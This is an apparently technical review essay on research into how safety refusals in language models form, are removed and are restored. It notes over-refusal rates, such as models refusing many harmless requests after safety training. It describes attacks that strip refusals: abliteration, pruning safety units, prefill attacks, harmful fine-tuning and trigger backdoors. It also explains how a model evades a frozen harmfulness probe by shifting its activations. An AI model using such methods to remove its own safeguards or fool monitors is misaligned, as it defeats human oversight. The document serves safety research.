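Li and Kim hypothesize that safety alignment teaches such a model "the correct reasoning direction" and a simple refusal mechanism with reserved options, which are a few stock refusals to fall back on. By reasoning direction they mean the model's internal choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which they treat as a two-way classification. Unlike the refusal direction, it isn't a direction in the activations. They think current training holds a model to the right choice for only a limited number of tokens. If a model could choose again at every token, they add, the word "superficial" might no longer be needed.

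They inferred from this that a small part of the network should be enough for safety, and looked for that part by removing neurons and channels. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of these units mattered for safety and hardly at all for other tasks. Removing them raised attack success without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on general benchmarks fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. Removing a different 14.8%, which the researchers had classed as redundant, raised attack success by one percentage point. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% of the units raised attack success from 29% to 93%.

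Removing these units can show that refusal depends on them, but not that they produce it alone. Li and Kim say that safety relies on these units but is not built from them. In their next experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on a general instruction dataset raised its rate of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 18.8%. When they froze the safety units and every unit that served both safety and other tasks, about 72% of the total, the rate still reached 9.0%, so about half of the increase came through parts of the model that they had not linked to safety.

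*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial knowledge accounts for a large share of alignment in general, but that the rest involves reasoning and the use of context. The hypothesis fits Llama 2's stock refusals well, but it would be a worse fit for a model that takes the purpose of a request into account.

### Why the training signal falls on the opening

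Qi and colleagues attributed shallowness to what the training data leave out. Two later papers explain it through the mathematics of training. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that early tokens receive larger gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight. An early token becomes context for everything after it, so the weights behind it also receive gradients from many later predictions. A late token contributes only to its own prediction, and its gradient has to pass through a longer context, which they say dilutes it.

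Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence is indirect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 some twenty tokens later. They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does. On harmful requests there were about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 later on, most of them punctuation and formatting. If training had taught the model less about safety at later positions, one might expect more base-favoured tokens there. They attribute the early surplus to competing pressures in training.

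*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a simpler mechanism. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so training has little left to correct. The training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If a base model gives "I" a 1% chance as the first word, the loss is 4.6. If it then gives each of the next words of the refusal a 90% chance, the loss at each is about 0.1, and the gradients are also small. The paper proves a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

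The second account seems better. It explains why a base model needs only a refusal opening to behave safely, and it predicts that a model will learn readily at late positions whenever the training text there is unlikely under the model. A refusal that interrupts a harmful answer is unlikely in this sense, and 256 such examples were enough to change Llama 2's behavior deep into its answers. If position alone weakened the training signal, those examples should have had much less effect.

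When Bach and colleagues penalised the base-favoured tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, the success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most other benchmarks changed little. They also built the same penalty into extra training of intact instruct models. This reduced the success rate of longer prefills from 90.1% to 14.8% for the Llama model, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

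### Uniform openings and stable rank

The shared opening of refusals may also explain why abliteration works. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how refusal forms in OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion weights. Training makes a first word more likely by pushing the model's final activation towards that word's fixed vector. If every refusal in the data begins with "I", training pushes the activations for requests about fraud, weapons and malware in the same direction. A single direction then separates refused requests from answered ones, whatever their subject.

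Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. It is the total squared length of the vectors divided by the squared length that lies along their strongest common direction. Four vectors equal to (2, 0) have a total squared length of 16, all along one direction, so their stable rank is 1. If one of them becomes (0, 2), the strongest direction holds 12 of the 16, and the stable rank is 16 / 12, or about 1.33. With two of each, the stable rank is 16 / 8, or 2. Ordinary rank is 2 in both of the last two cases, since it counts a direction however little the vectors use it.

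For opening words, each word counts as a separate direction, so the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1.25 if eight in ten refusals begin with "I", and 5 if refusals are split equally among five opening words.

In OLMo-2, the activation changes that separate 60 refused requests from harmless ones had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Labunets computed the activation changes that a small training step on refusal openings would cause, and their stable rank was about as low. The average of these computed changes also pointed along the refusal direction, though the two sets of directions matched only partly. The base model had no direction whose deletion mattered, but the model had one after supervised fine-tuning. That direction changed little in the later published training stages, although deleting it reduced refusals more after those stages.

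Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only how many different words the refusals began with, from 1 to 16. To keep the versions comparable, Labunets stopped training each one once it refused about 60% of the questions. Versions with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and deleting a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Because all versions were trained on the same questions, the form of the refusals caused these differences.

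The experiment used one small model with supervised training only, and the calculations cover only the first token of each answer. Labunets also left out attacks that delete several directions at once, which would be the natural way to attack a refusal spread over several directions. Varied openings weaken one known attack, but Labunets doubts they would be a complete defence.

### Extended refusals

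Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the refusals more radically. Each refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines and gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three instruct models on 4,289 such refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions, then abliterated both the fine-tuned models and the originals.

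| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The deletion did more unintended damage to the new models. Llama's share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89.1%, and its score on a knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8, whereas the original had lost less than a point. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this to mean that extended refusals tie safety more closely to the model's general abilities.

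They explain the resistance by the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which abliteration shrank less in the extended-refusal models. But distance alone can't explain their Llama results. After abliteration, the distance was smaller in the extended-refusal model (61.0) than in the original (83.3), yet the extended-refusal model refused 92.7% of harmful requests and the original refused only 20.7%.

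The result may have a simpler explanation. The attack looks for the refusal direction just before the answer begins, and if a model always opens with a neutral overview, the refusal may not yet be determined at that point. An attacker who searched further into the answer might do better. The comparison is also with the original models, which lacked the thousands of extra safety examples, so some of the gain may come from having more examples, whatever their form. Still, the result shows that layered safety can defeat the standard form of abliteration, which the weight repairs based on the old direction could not do.

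### Supervised, reasoning-augmented and preference training

These interventions all changed the training text. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also changed the training method, and they started from base models so that no earlier safety training could interfere. They compared supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and the preference method ORPO. The table shows attack success on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set.

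| Model | Base | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

Reasoning helped little here, but it helped a lot on a second set of 420 requests, where it cut attack success for the Llama model from 34.3% to 6.7%. It also reduced over-refusal. The Gemma model trained with reasoning refused 0.8% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 36.0% after plain supervised training and 31.6% after ORPO.

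The internal mechanisms differed too. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and in all three families the supervised and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, the attention head that worked against refusal after supervised training had less than half that effect after ORPO. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, a component that processes each token separately. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effect under all three methods, so the mechanism depends on the original architecture as well as the training.

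ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its dataset had 11,179 prompts, against 20,000 for the other two methods, and a different mixture of data could account for part of its advantage. The rankings of components were also unstable for the Gemma models trained by supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, where rankings from resampled data correlated at only 0.45 and 0.39. Still, reasoning produced a distinct mechanism in all three model families. If two training methods applied to the same base model give different refusal mechanisms, a new mechanism in a re-aligned model may reflect only the method of repair, and need not mean that the safety removal destroyed the old one.

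### Depth in layers and the cost of removal

Safety training can evidently alter a model throughout its layers even when it mainly changes the first words of an answer. Li and Kim compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone with its activations for the same request followed by a refusal or by a compliant opening. In aligned models, the request alone was closer to the version with a refusal, and the gap between the two distances was large in every layer, including the earliest. In models with instruction training but no safety training, the gap was smaller and built up over the first eight layers. These distances don't prove that the early layers cause refusal, and Li and Kim call their evidence necessary but not sufficient. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used patching to test for causal effects and found the strongest ones in late layers, though eight of their nine trained models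 showed some effect from the first layer on.

A model's activations can still distinguish harmful from harmless text while it continues a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn into the middle of its answers and measured the activations at those tokens. The activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the further the answer had gone. The difference was much weaker at the answer's own words, which may be why it doesn't stop the model from continuing.

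Token depth is a poor guide to how easily safety training can be removed. Shallow safety is certainly easy to lose. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on a standard set of harmless instructions weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tunes of seven chat models, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. These fine-tunes used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them, and full fine-tuning did more damage. But deeper safety is not hard to remove either, since attacks still succeeded 55.2% of the time on the model that had learned to turn back from a harmful answer. Resistance to one kind of removal is also weak evidence of resistance to another. *INSEP* (2026) tested a range of defences, most of them designed against abliteration, and after 100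 steps of harmful fine-tuning every defended model's harm score was within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

Re-alignment can likewise restore refusal without adding depth. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on general instructions until their safety declined, then repaired them with the same penalty on base-favoured tokens. On plain requests, the repair reduced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B from 25.5% to 1.0%, slightly below the original model's 1.4%. Under prefilling, the repaired model gave harmful answers 44.5% of the time, down from 78.4% before repair but close to the original's 47.4%. In their tests on intact models, the same training had cut the success of prefilling by about half or more, though those tests started from different attack rates, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

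## How few safety examples bring refusal back

In 2023, a year before their work on token depth, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo safety training. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they compromised a GPT model with ten such examples, for less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning on harmless data can do similar damage, and several groups have since found that a handful of safety examples repairs it.

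### Layered safety under harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra safety training protects a model from this damage. They trained copies of both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. In the larger set, GPT-4o had written an explicit refusal for each harmful prompt. Both amounts cut attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, to zero.

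They then fine-tuned all the models on harmless instructions from Alpaca or Dolly, two public datasets. The table shows attack success before and after full fine-tuning or LoRA.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 Alpaca | Full, 100 Dolly | LoRA, 100 Alpaca | LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
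| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, plain instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the models trained on 256 extra safety examples were less safe than the plain instruct models in all four comparisons, by 4 to 10 percentage points. The models trained on 10,000 extra examples were safer than the plain ones in three of the four, but the gap was large only for Llama on Alpaca. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. Each figure averages two training runs, and elsewhere in the paper Guo and colleagues report Llama results for random samples of 100 Alpaca examples that differ from these by up to 3.8 points.

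With LoRA, the plain Llama model was slightly safer after 100 examples than at the start, while both layered versions had lost some of their safety. The layered Qwen models, by contrast, were safer than the plain one after 100 examples. After 5,000, both were less safe than the plain one, although they had started safer. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model will keep.

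Full fine-tuning also damaged the model's knowledge. Training on 100 Alpaca examples cut the plain Llama model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, and training on 5,000 cut it to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Attack success barely changed between the two amounts, so refusal had collapsed early while knowledge kept declining. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples better illustrates that safety is more fragile than ability, since attack success rose by 38.6 points while the MMLU score fell by only 3.3.

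The layered models' measured loss of safety also depends on the test. On the StrongREJECT requests, the plain Llama model resisted 44.8% of attacks and the version with 10,000 extra examples resisted 90.5%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, that version resisted 47.0%. By this measure, fine-tuning removed nearly all the safety gained from the extra examples and left the model about as safe as the plain instruct model was before fine-tuning. On HEx-PHI, it left the model far less safe than that.

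One earlier explanation was that models lose refusal because of a few unusual training examples, whose gradients conflict with those that support refusal. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. After training on these, attack success on the three Llama models was still between 52.7% and 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. In one of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples led to higher attack success than the random ones. Avoiding conflict usually lowers attack success, but ordinary examples are enough to break refusal.

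### Ten examples, fifty examples and a fixed opening

The repair needed even less data. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero in both model families after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The detailed results cover only the layered models, so they don't show whether layered safety returns faster than the original kind.

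The repair restored refusal but not lost knowledge. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the two layered Llama models scored 30.6% and 27.6% on MMLU, and the repair raised these scores only to 32.7% and 28.1%. Lost knowledge cannot explain the fall in attack success, because models with similarly low scores gave harmful answers most of the time before the repair. Guo and colleagues call the repair's effect on ability minimal, which is true of the LoRA models, whose scores changed by about two points at most. But on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 10,000 extra examples lost 10.6 and 13.0 points, respectively.

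Guo and colleagues also tried starting every answer with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights. This cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the fine-tuned models must have retained what they needed to refuse.

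The base models that Qi and colleagues tested had no safety training, yet they responded to a refusal opening in the same way, so that response alone doesn't support the inference. Comparing the two layered models is more informative. Both had been through the same harmless fine-tuning, but the one with more safety training responded much more strongly to the phrase. Some trace of that training had probably survived, even if it was only a stronger habit of continuing a refusal once started.

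### The routing account

Guo and colleagues explain both the collapse and the recovery of refusal as a routing problem. They argue that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects these to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs the connection close to the output but leaves most of the representations intact. They offer three kinds of evidence.

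The first is Fisher curvature, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. If the weights move a small distance α in one direction, then

change in behaviour ≈ ½ × λ × α²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. With a curvature of 2, a step of 0.1 produces a change of 0.01. If the curvature were 11.2 times as high, the same step would produce a change of 0.112.

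The most sensitive direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for refusal, compared with 27.1% for answering science questions, so refusal depends on fewer directions. Extra safety training reduced the curvature for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, it remained low in the middle layers but rose to 11.2 times its previous value in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

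These changes may result from losing refusal rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the gradients for a refusal answer, which shrink as the refusal becomes more likely. At the model's output, the gradient for a word is 1 minus the word's probability. Raising the probability from 50% to 99% cuts the gradient from 0.5 to 0.01, and the estimated curvature, which depends on the gradient's square, falls by a factor of 2,500. Safety training would therefore lower the estimated curvature by making refusals likely, and losing refusal would raise it again. Low curvature should also have made the layered models hard to disturb, yet 100 examples were enough to disturb them.

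The second kind of evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. Guo and colleagues compared the highest score among a set of refusal words with the highest among a set of compliant ones:

margin = best refusal score − best compliance score

In the Llama model with 10,000 extra examples, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. The refusal score's continued rise is the most direct sign that a refusal signal had survived. However, the scores were measured on harmful requests, and without a comparison with harmless ones, we can't tell whether the surviving signal still distinguished between the two.

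Activation patching provides the third. Guo and colleagues copied the activation at the first position of the answer from the model before fine-tuning into the model after it, one layer at a time, and measured

effect = (patched margin − unpatched margin) / (donor's margin − unpatched margin)

Suppose the margin is −3 in the fine-tuned model and +5 in the safe donor model. A patch that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to 4.75 closes 7.75 points of the 8-point gap, an effect of 96.9%. The measured effect at the final layer was also 96.9%. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the safe one, made the safe model's margin negative.

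An effect close to 100% after the final layer is weak evidence of where the damage lies. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into word scores, so copying the activation copies nearly everything that determines the first word, wherever the damage is. The results from earlier layers are more informative. There the effect grew with depth, which fits damage near the output but also fits damage that builds up gradually. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) adds a useful control by also copying activations from an unrelated harmless prompt, which had almost no effect.

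### One safety example

Zhang and colleagues used only one example for the repair, a question about getting around security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They trained each damaged model on it for ten passes, so that one example still produced several weight updates. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so they used ten for GPT-4.1. The table shows attack success on models they had first fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

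| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples. It even worked when the harmful data included a compliant answer to the same question used in the repair. Scores on the tasks the models had learned during fine-tuning hardly changed. Adding more safety examples improved safety only a little and noticeably reduced those scores.

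Each model returned to near its original level, with Mistral again less safe than Qwen, and Qwen less safe than Llama. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for this order to recur. This suggests that the original safety training had survived, although differences between the base models could produce the same order. Mistral also ended 7.2 points below its original rate, so the example must have added something.

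Zhang and colleagues chose the example from 256 candidates. Their selection method favoured examples that would bring the damaged model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's, so it used more information than the one question and answer it selected. But the choice was not critical, because when they repaired Llama 2 with an example from a single category of harm, attack success fell from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%, depending on the category.

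One successful example, barely a refusal, paired the request "Tell me something bad" with a reply saying that the model did not understand the question. Training on it reduced attack success to zero for both Llama models and GPT-4.1. The example may have reactivated the models' old refusals, or it may have taught them a general habit of not engaging with anything that sounds bad. Attack success would be zero in either case, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

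To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient it produces. They split the gradient for each weight matrix into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and calculated how much of the total the strongest patterns held:

share held by the top k = (sum of their squared strengths) / (sum of all squared strengths)

If three patterns have strengths of 10, 3 and 1, the top pattern holds 100 / 110, or 91%, of the total squared strength. In the four open models examined, the top 20 patterns held between 86% and 95%. The gradient from one general refusal had an overlap score of 0.75 to 0.94 out of 1 with the average gradient from all 256 examples, so one example pushes the weights in much the same direction as a full safety dataset.

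This explains why the examples are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that earlier safety training made them effective. A gradient can't have more independent patterns than the text has tokens, so any short text will produce a fairly concentrated one. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on how concentrated the curvature is, not on the size of the model. Consistent with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. But the proof doesn't depend on a model's history, so it would apply equally to a base model that met the same assumptions.

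### Repair without safety data

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired models with no safety examples, using only the weights before and after fine-tuning. They treat the change in each weight matrix as a few strong patterns that carry the new task, mixed with many weak ones left over from the randomness of training. Their method keeps the strong patterns and reverses the weak ones. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths are 9, 4, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the median is 1, so the method keeps only the first two.

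Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were tested for safety after fine-tuning on common-sense puzzles (Winogrande), general questions (WikiQA) or medical questions (MedQA). Each cell of the table shows the refusal rates of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

| Model and task | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0% → 81.0% → 94.5% | 2.8% → 0.8% → 1.2% |
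| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0% → 100.0% → 97.0% | 2.8% → 15.6% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0% → 99.5% → 91.5% | 2.0% → 4.4% → 1.2% |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0% → 75.5% → 84.0% | 8.0% → 3.6% → 5.6% |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5% → 84.5% → 87.5% | 7.6% → 4.4% → 6.8% |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5% → 79.0% → 84.0% | 7.6% → 4.0% → 5.2% |

The repair recovered most of the lost refusals wherever fine-tuning had reduced them. It also corrected Qwen after fine-tuning on WikiQA had made it refuse too many harmless requests. The repair did less to reduce the severity of harmful answers. Llama's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.048 to 0.140 after fine-tuning on Winogrande, and the repair lowered it only to 0.093. Across a wider set of fine-tuning tasks, repaired models kept an average of 97.3% of their accuracy on the new task.

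This method's success shows that much of the lost refusal came from weight changes that the new task didn't need. That is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusal depends on few directions, since a weak change spread over the whole matrix can still disturb a sensitive direction. But the method puts some of the original weights back, so its success cannot show that the fine-tuned model still contained its safety training. The damage here was also mild, and a model whose safety training was removed on purpose may comply because of the strong patterns, which this repair would keep.

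### Re-aligning emergently misaligned models

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced this effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then retrained the model on secure code, and after 35 updates on about 120 examples, the share of malicious answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of updates on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

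The model retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one retrained on health advice, so data from another subject seems to have suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour without fully removing the insecure coding it spread from. On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 updates. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

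Narrow fine-tuning also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training, about as much as it misaligned the ordinary model. The researchers tested re-alignment only on the ordinary model. Retraining the version without safety training on the same secure code would have shown whether fast re-alignment depends on earlier safety training.

Later studies also find that recovery is fast, but they raise doubts about its cause. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested 12 ways of misaligning a model against each of 12 realignment datasets. Most pairings left little misalignment, whether or not the dataset was related to the way the model had been misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also saw almost immediate realignment at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths equalised, its models could again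 go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The same check would be useful for refusal, since refusals are usually much shorter than harmful answers.

A repaired model may also still behave badly in particular circumstances. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies often removed misalignment on standard tests but left it in place when a prompt resembled the original bad data. Zhang and colleagues tested for a similar effect in refusal by training models to comply whenever a request contained a trigger. Even with the trigger present, their single safety example cut attack success from 92.7% to zero in Llama-3.1 and to 10.6% in Qwen. However, they tested one known trigger, and a model may have picked up others that nobody planted.

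### From fast recovery to surviving safety

None of these studies trained a base model on the same few safety examples, so relearning savings cannot be calculated from their results. The comparison matters more if the routing account is right, because a base model would then already have representations of harm from pretraining and might need only a few examples to connect them to refusal.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* is the nearest thing to a base-model control. It trained the first LLaMA models and Falcon-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Guo and colleagues needed only ten, about 98% fewer than 500, but this comparison means very little because the models, training methods and tests differed. The LLaMA models were also learning to follow instructions at the same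 time, and 100 safety examples made up only 0.5% of their training data, whereas safety examples were all or most of the data in the repairs.

Other evidence suggests that restored models resemble the originals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared how unlikely each of a set of harmful examples was under a restored Qwen model and under the original. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.460 on ordinary instructions. The paper presents this as evidence that the original safety remained accessible after fine-tuning. But two models can behave this similarly and still differ in mechanism, and a repair that aims to match the original would produce agreement whether or not the original safety had remained accessible.

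It is also unclear whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and Zhang and colleagues mention over-refusal only for a variant that edits the weights directly, where too strong an edit made the model reject ordinary requests. Their main repair left task scores intact, so the models cannot have been refusing everything, but the tasks were questions about databases and school mathematics, which do not sound harmful. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

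Two other studies did check for over-refusal. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports no over-refusal problem in its repaired reasoning models, although it counted refusals by matching phrases. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a model to give a fixed refusal and found that it refused 9.2% of harmless but sensitive prompts and 76.0% of unsafe ones. Teaching a model a stock refusal therefore doesn't necessarily make it refuse indiscriminately, and the model may still fail to refuse many unsafe requests.

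Low attack success does not prove that refusal has returned. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compared a test for explicit refusals with a safety judge on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of those cases the judge rated the answer safe although it contained no recognisable refusal. A repaired model could likewise have a low attack success rate because it gives vague or evasive answers instead of refusing.

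Guo, Zhang, Abro and their colleagues also did not try to remove safety from a repaired model a second time. The layered models give indirect evidence of what would happen. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised attack success to between 71.0% and 85.7% after 256 safety examples had been added to an intact model, so there is little reason to expect ten safety examples to make a damaged model more resistant.

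## An abliterated Llama model made safe by a different route

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a group at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen re-aligned models without training them on example refusals, then tried to remove their safety a second time.

The group started with an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct and with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had learned to follow instructions but had never learned to refuse. Both models answered harmful requests freely. The Mistral model is close to the control needed to measure relearning savings, although it comes from a different family than the Llama model.

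### Training on activations instead of answers

Most safety training works on the text of answers. This group instead trained each model on the readings of a probe. For each token of an answer, the simplest version computes a score

z = w · h + b

where h is the activation at one layer, and w and b are numbers that the probe has learned. A positive score means harmful. The group first fitted the probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. At each of up to 50 steps, the model then answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests in its own words, and the probe scored every token of those answers. Training adjusted a LoRA addition to the weights to reduce

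probe loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)

This is called a hinge loss. A token that scores +0.8 adds 1.8 to the total, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. Training therefore pushes an activation toward the harmless side only until its score reaches −1.

A model could also reduce this loss by writing nonsense. To limit that, a second term penalises KL divergence from the starting model on ordinary instructions. This term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless tasks, but nothing in the training specifies what a good answer to a harmful request is.

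The group also tried replacing the single probe with 16 non-linear ones, all of which had to score a token as harmless. The paper calls this a polytope, after the many-sided region that the 16 boundaries enclose.

### How a model evades a frozen probe

The loss penalizes any token that scores above −1, including tokens in answers to harmless requests. If the probe is fixed, the model can therefore eliminate this loss by shifting all its activations in the same direction. Suppose harmful answers score +2 and harmless ones −2. Shifting every score by −3 gives −1 and −5, which brings the loss to zero. The two kinds of answer remain 4 apart, and the model can still write harmful answers.

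This happened with frozen probes, which the group fitted once and left unchanged. The loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 in both models. In the Llama model, the activations for harmful and harmless answers crossed the probe's boundary together within the first few steps.

The group fixed this by refitting the probe after each change to the model, training it a little further on the new activations for the same 1,500 labelled answers. In the example, the refitted boundary would lie midway between −1 and −5, and harmful answers would score +2 again, so the shift would not lower the loss. The model can then lower the loss only by writing answers that it represents much like harmless text, or by no longer representing the difference between harmful and harmless text. The refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so by the end they measured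 harmfulness along a very different direction.

These are the "updated" probes referred to below. The group also tested "retrained" probes, which it fitted from scratch after each change to the model.

### Safe answers without refusals

With updated probes, both models largely stopped giving usable harmful answers, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. These results are for the version from each training run with the lowest harm score among those that preserved at least 95% of the starting model's ability.

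The models often changed the subject instead. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At other times it appeared to comply but left out anything usable. It also produced broken text, once promising a strategy for posting fake reviews and then giving only a list of numbers. Mistral produced broken text especially often.

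Some of these answers are harmless only in the sense that they give no useful help. One reply to a request about driving someone to suicide enthusiastically welcomed the topic, then gave advice on listening and professional help. A StrongREJECT score does not measure how inappropriate such a reply is.

The damage was mostly limited to harmful requests. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes scored 0.62 on MMLU, up from 0.61, and 0.56 on school mathematics, up from 0.50. Its score for following detailed instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The three tests had fewer than 500 questions in total, so small changes could be due to chance.

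Over-refusal is harder to judge because the test counted only refusals, and the probe-trained models rarely refuse anything. They refused no more than 6% of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful. But a model could respond to a harmless question about "killing" a computer program with an evasive answer about something else and still pass.

Training on probes can change a model's behavior without breaking its text. The group used the same method to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest under pressure. With 16 non-linear probes, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 70%, and the answers stayed coherent.

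### Whether harmfulness stays readable

Training a model against a probe might make the model harder for probes to read. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" for similar reasons. The group therefore fitted new linear probes to the finished models and measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

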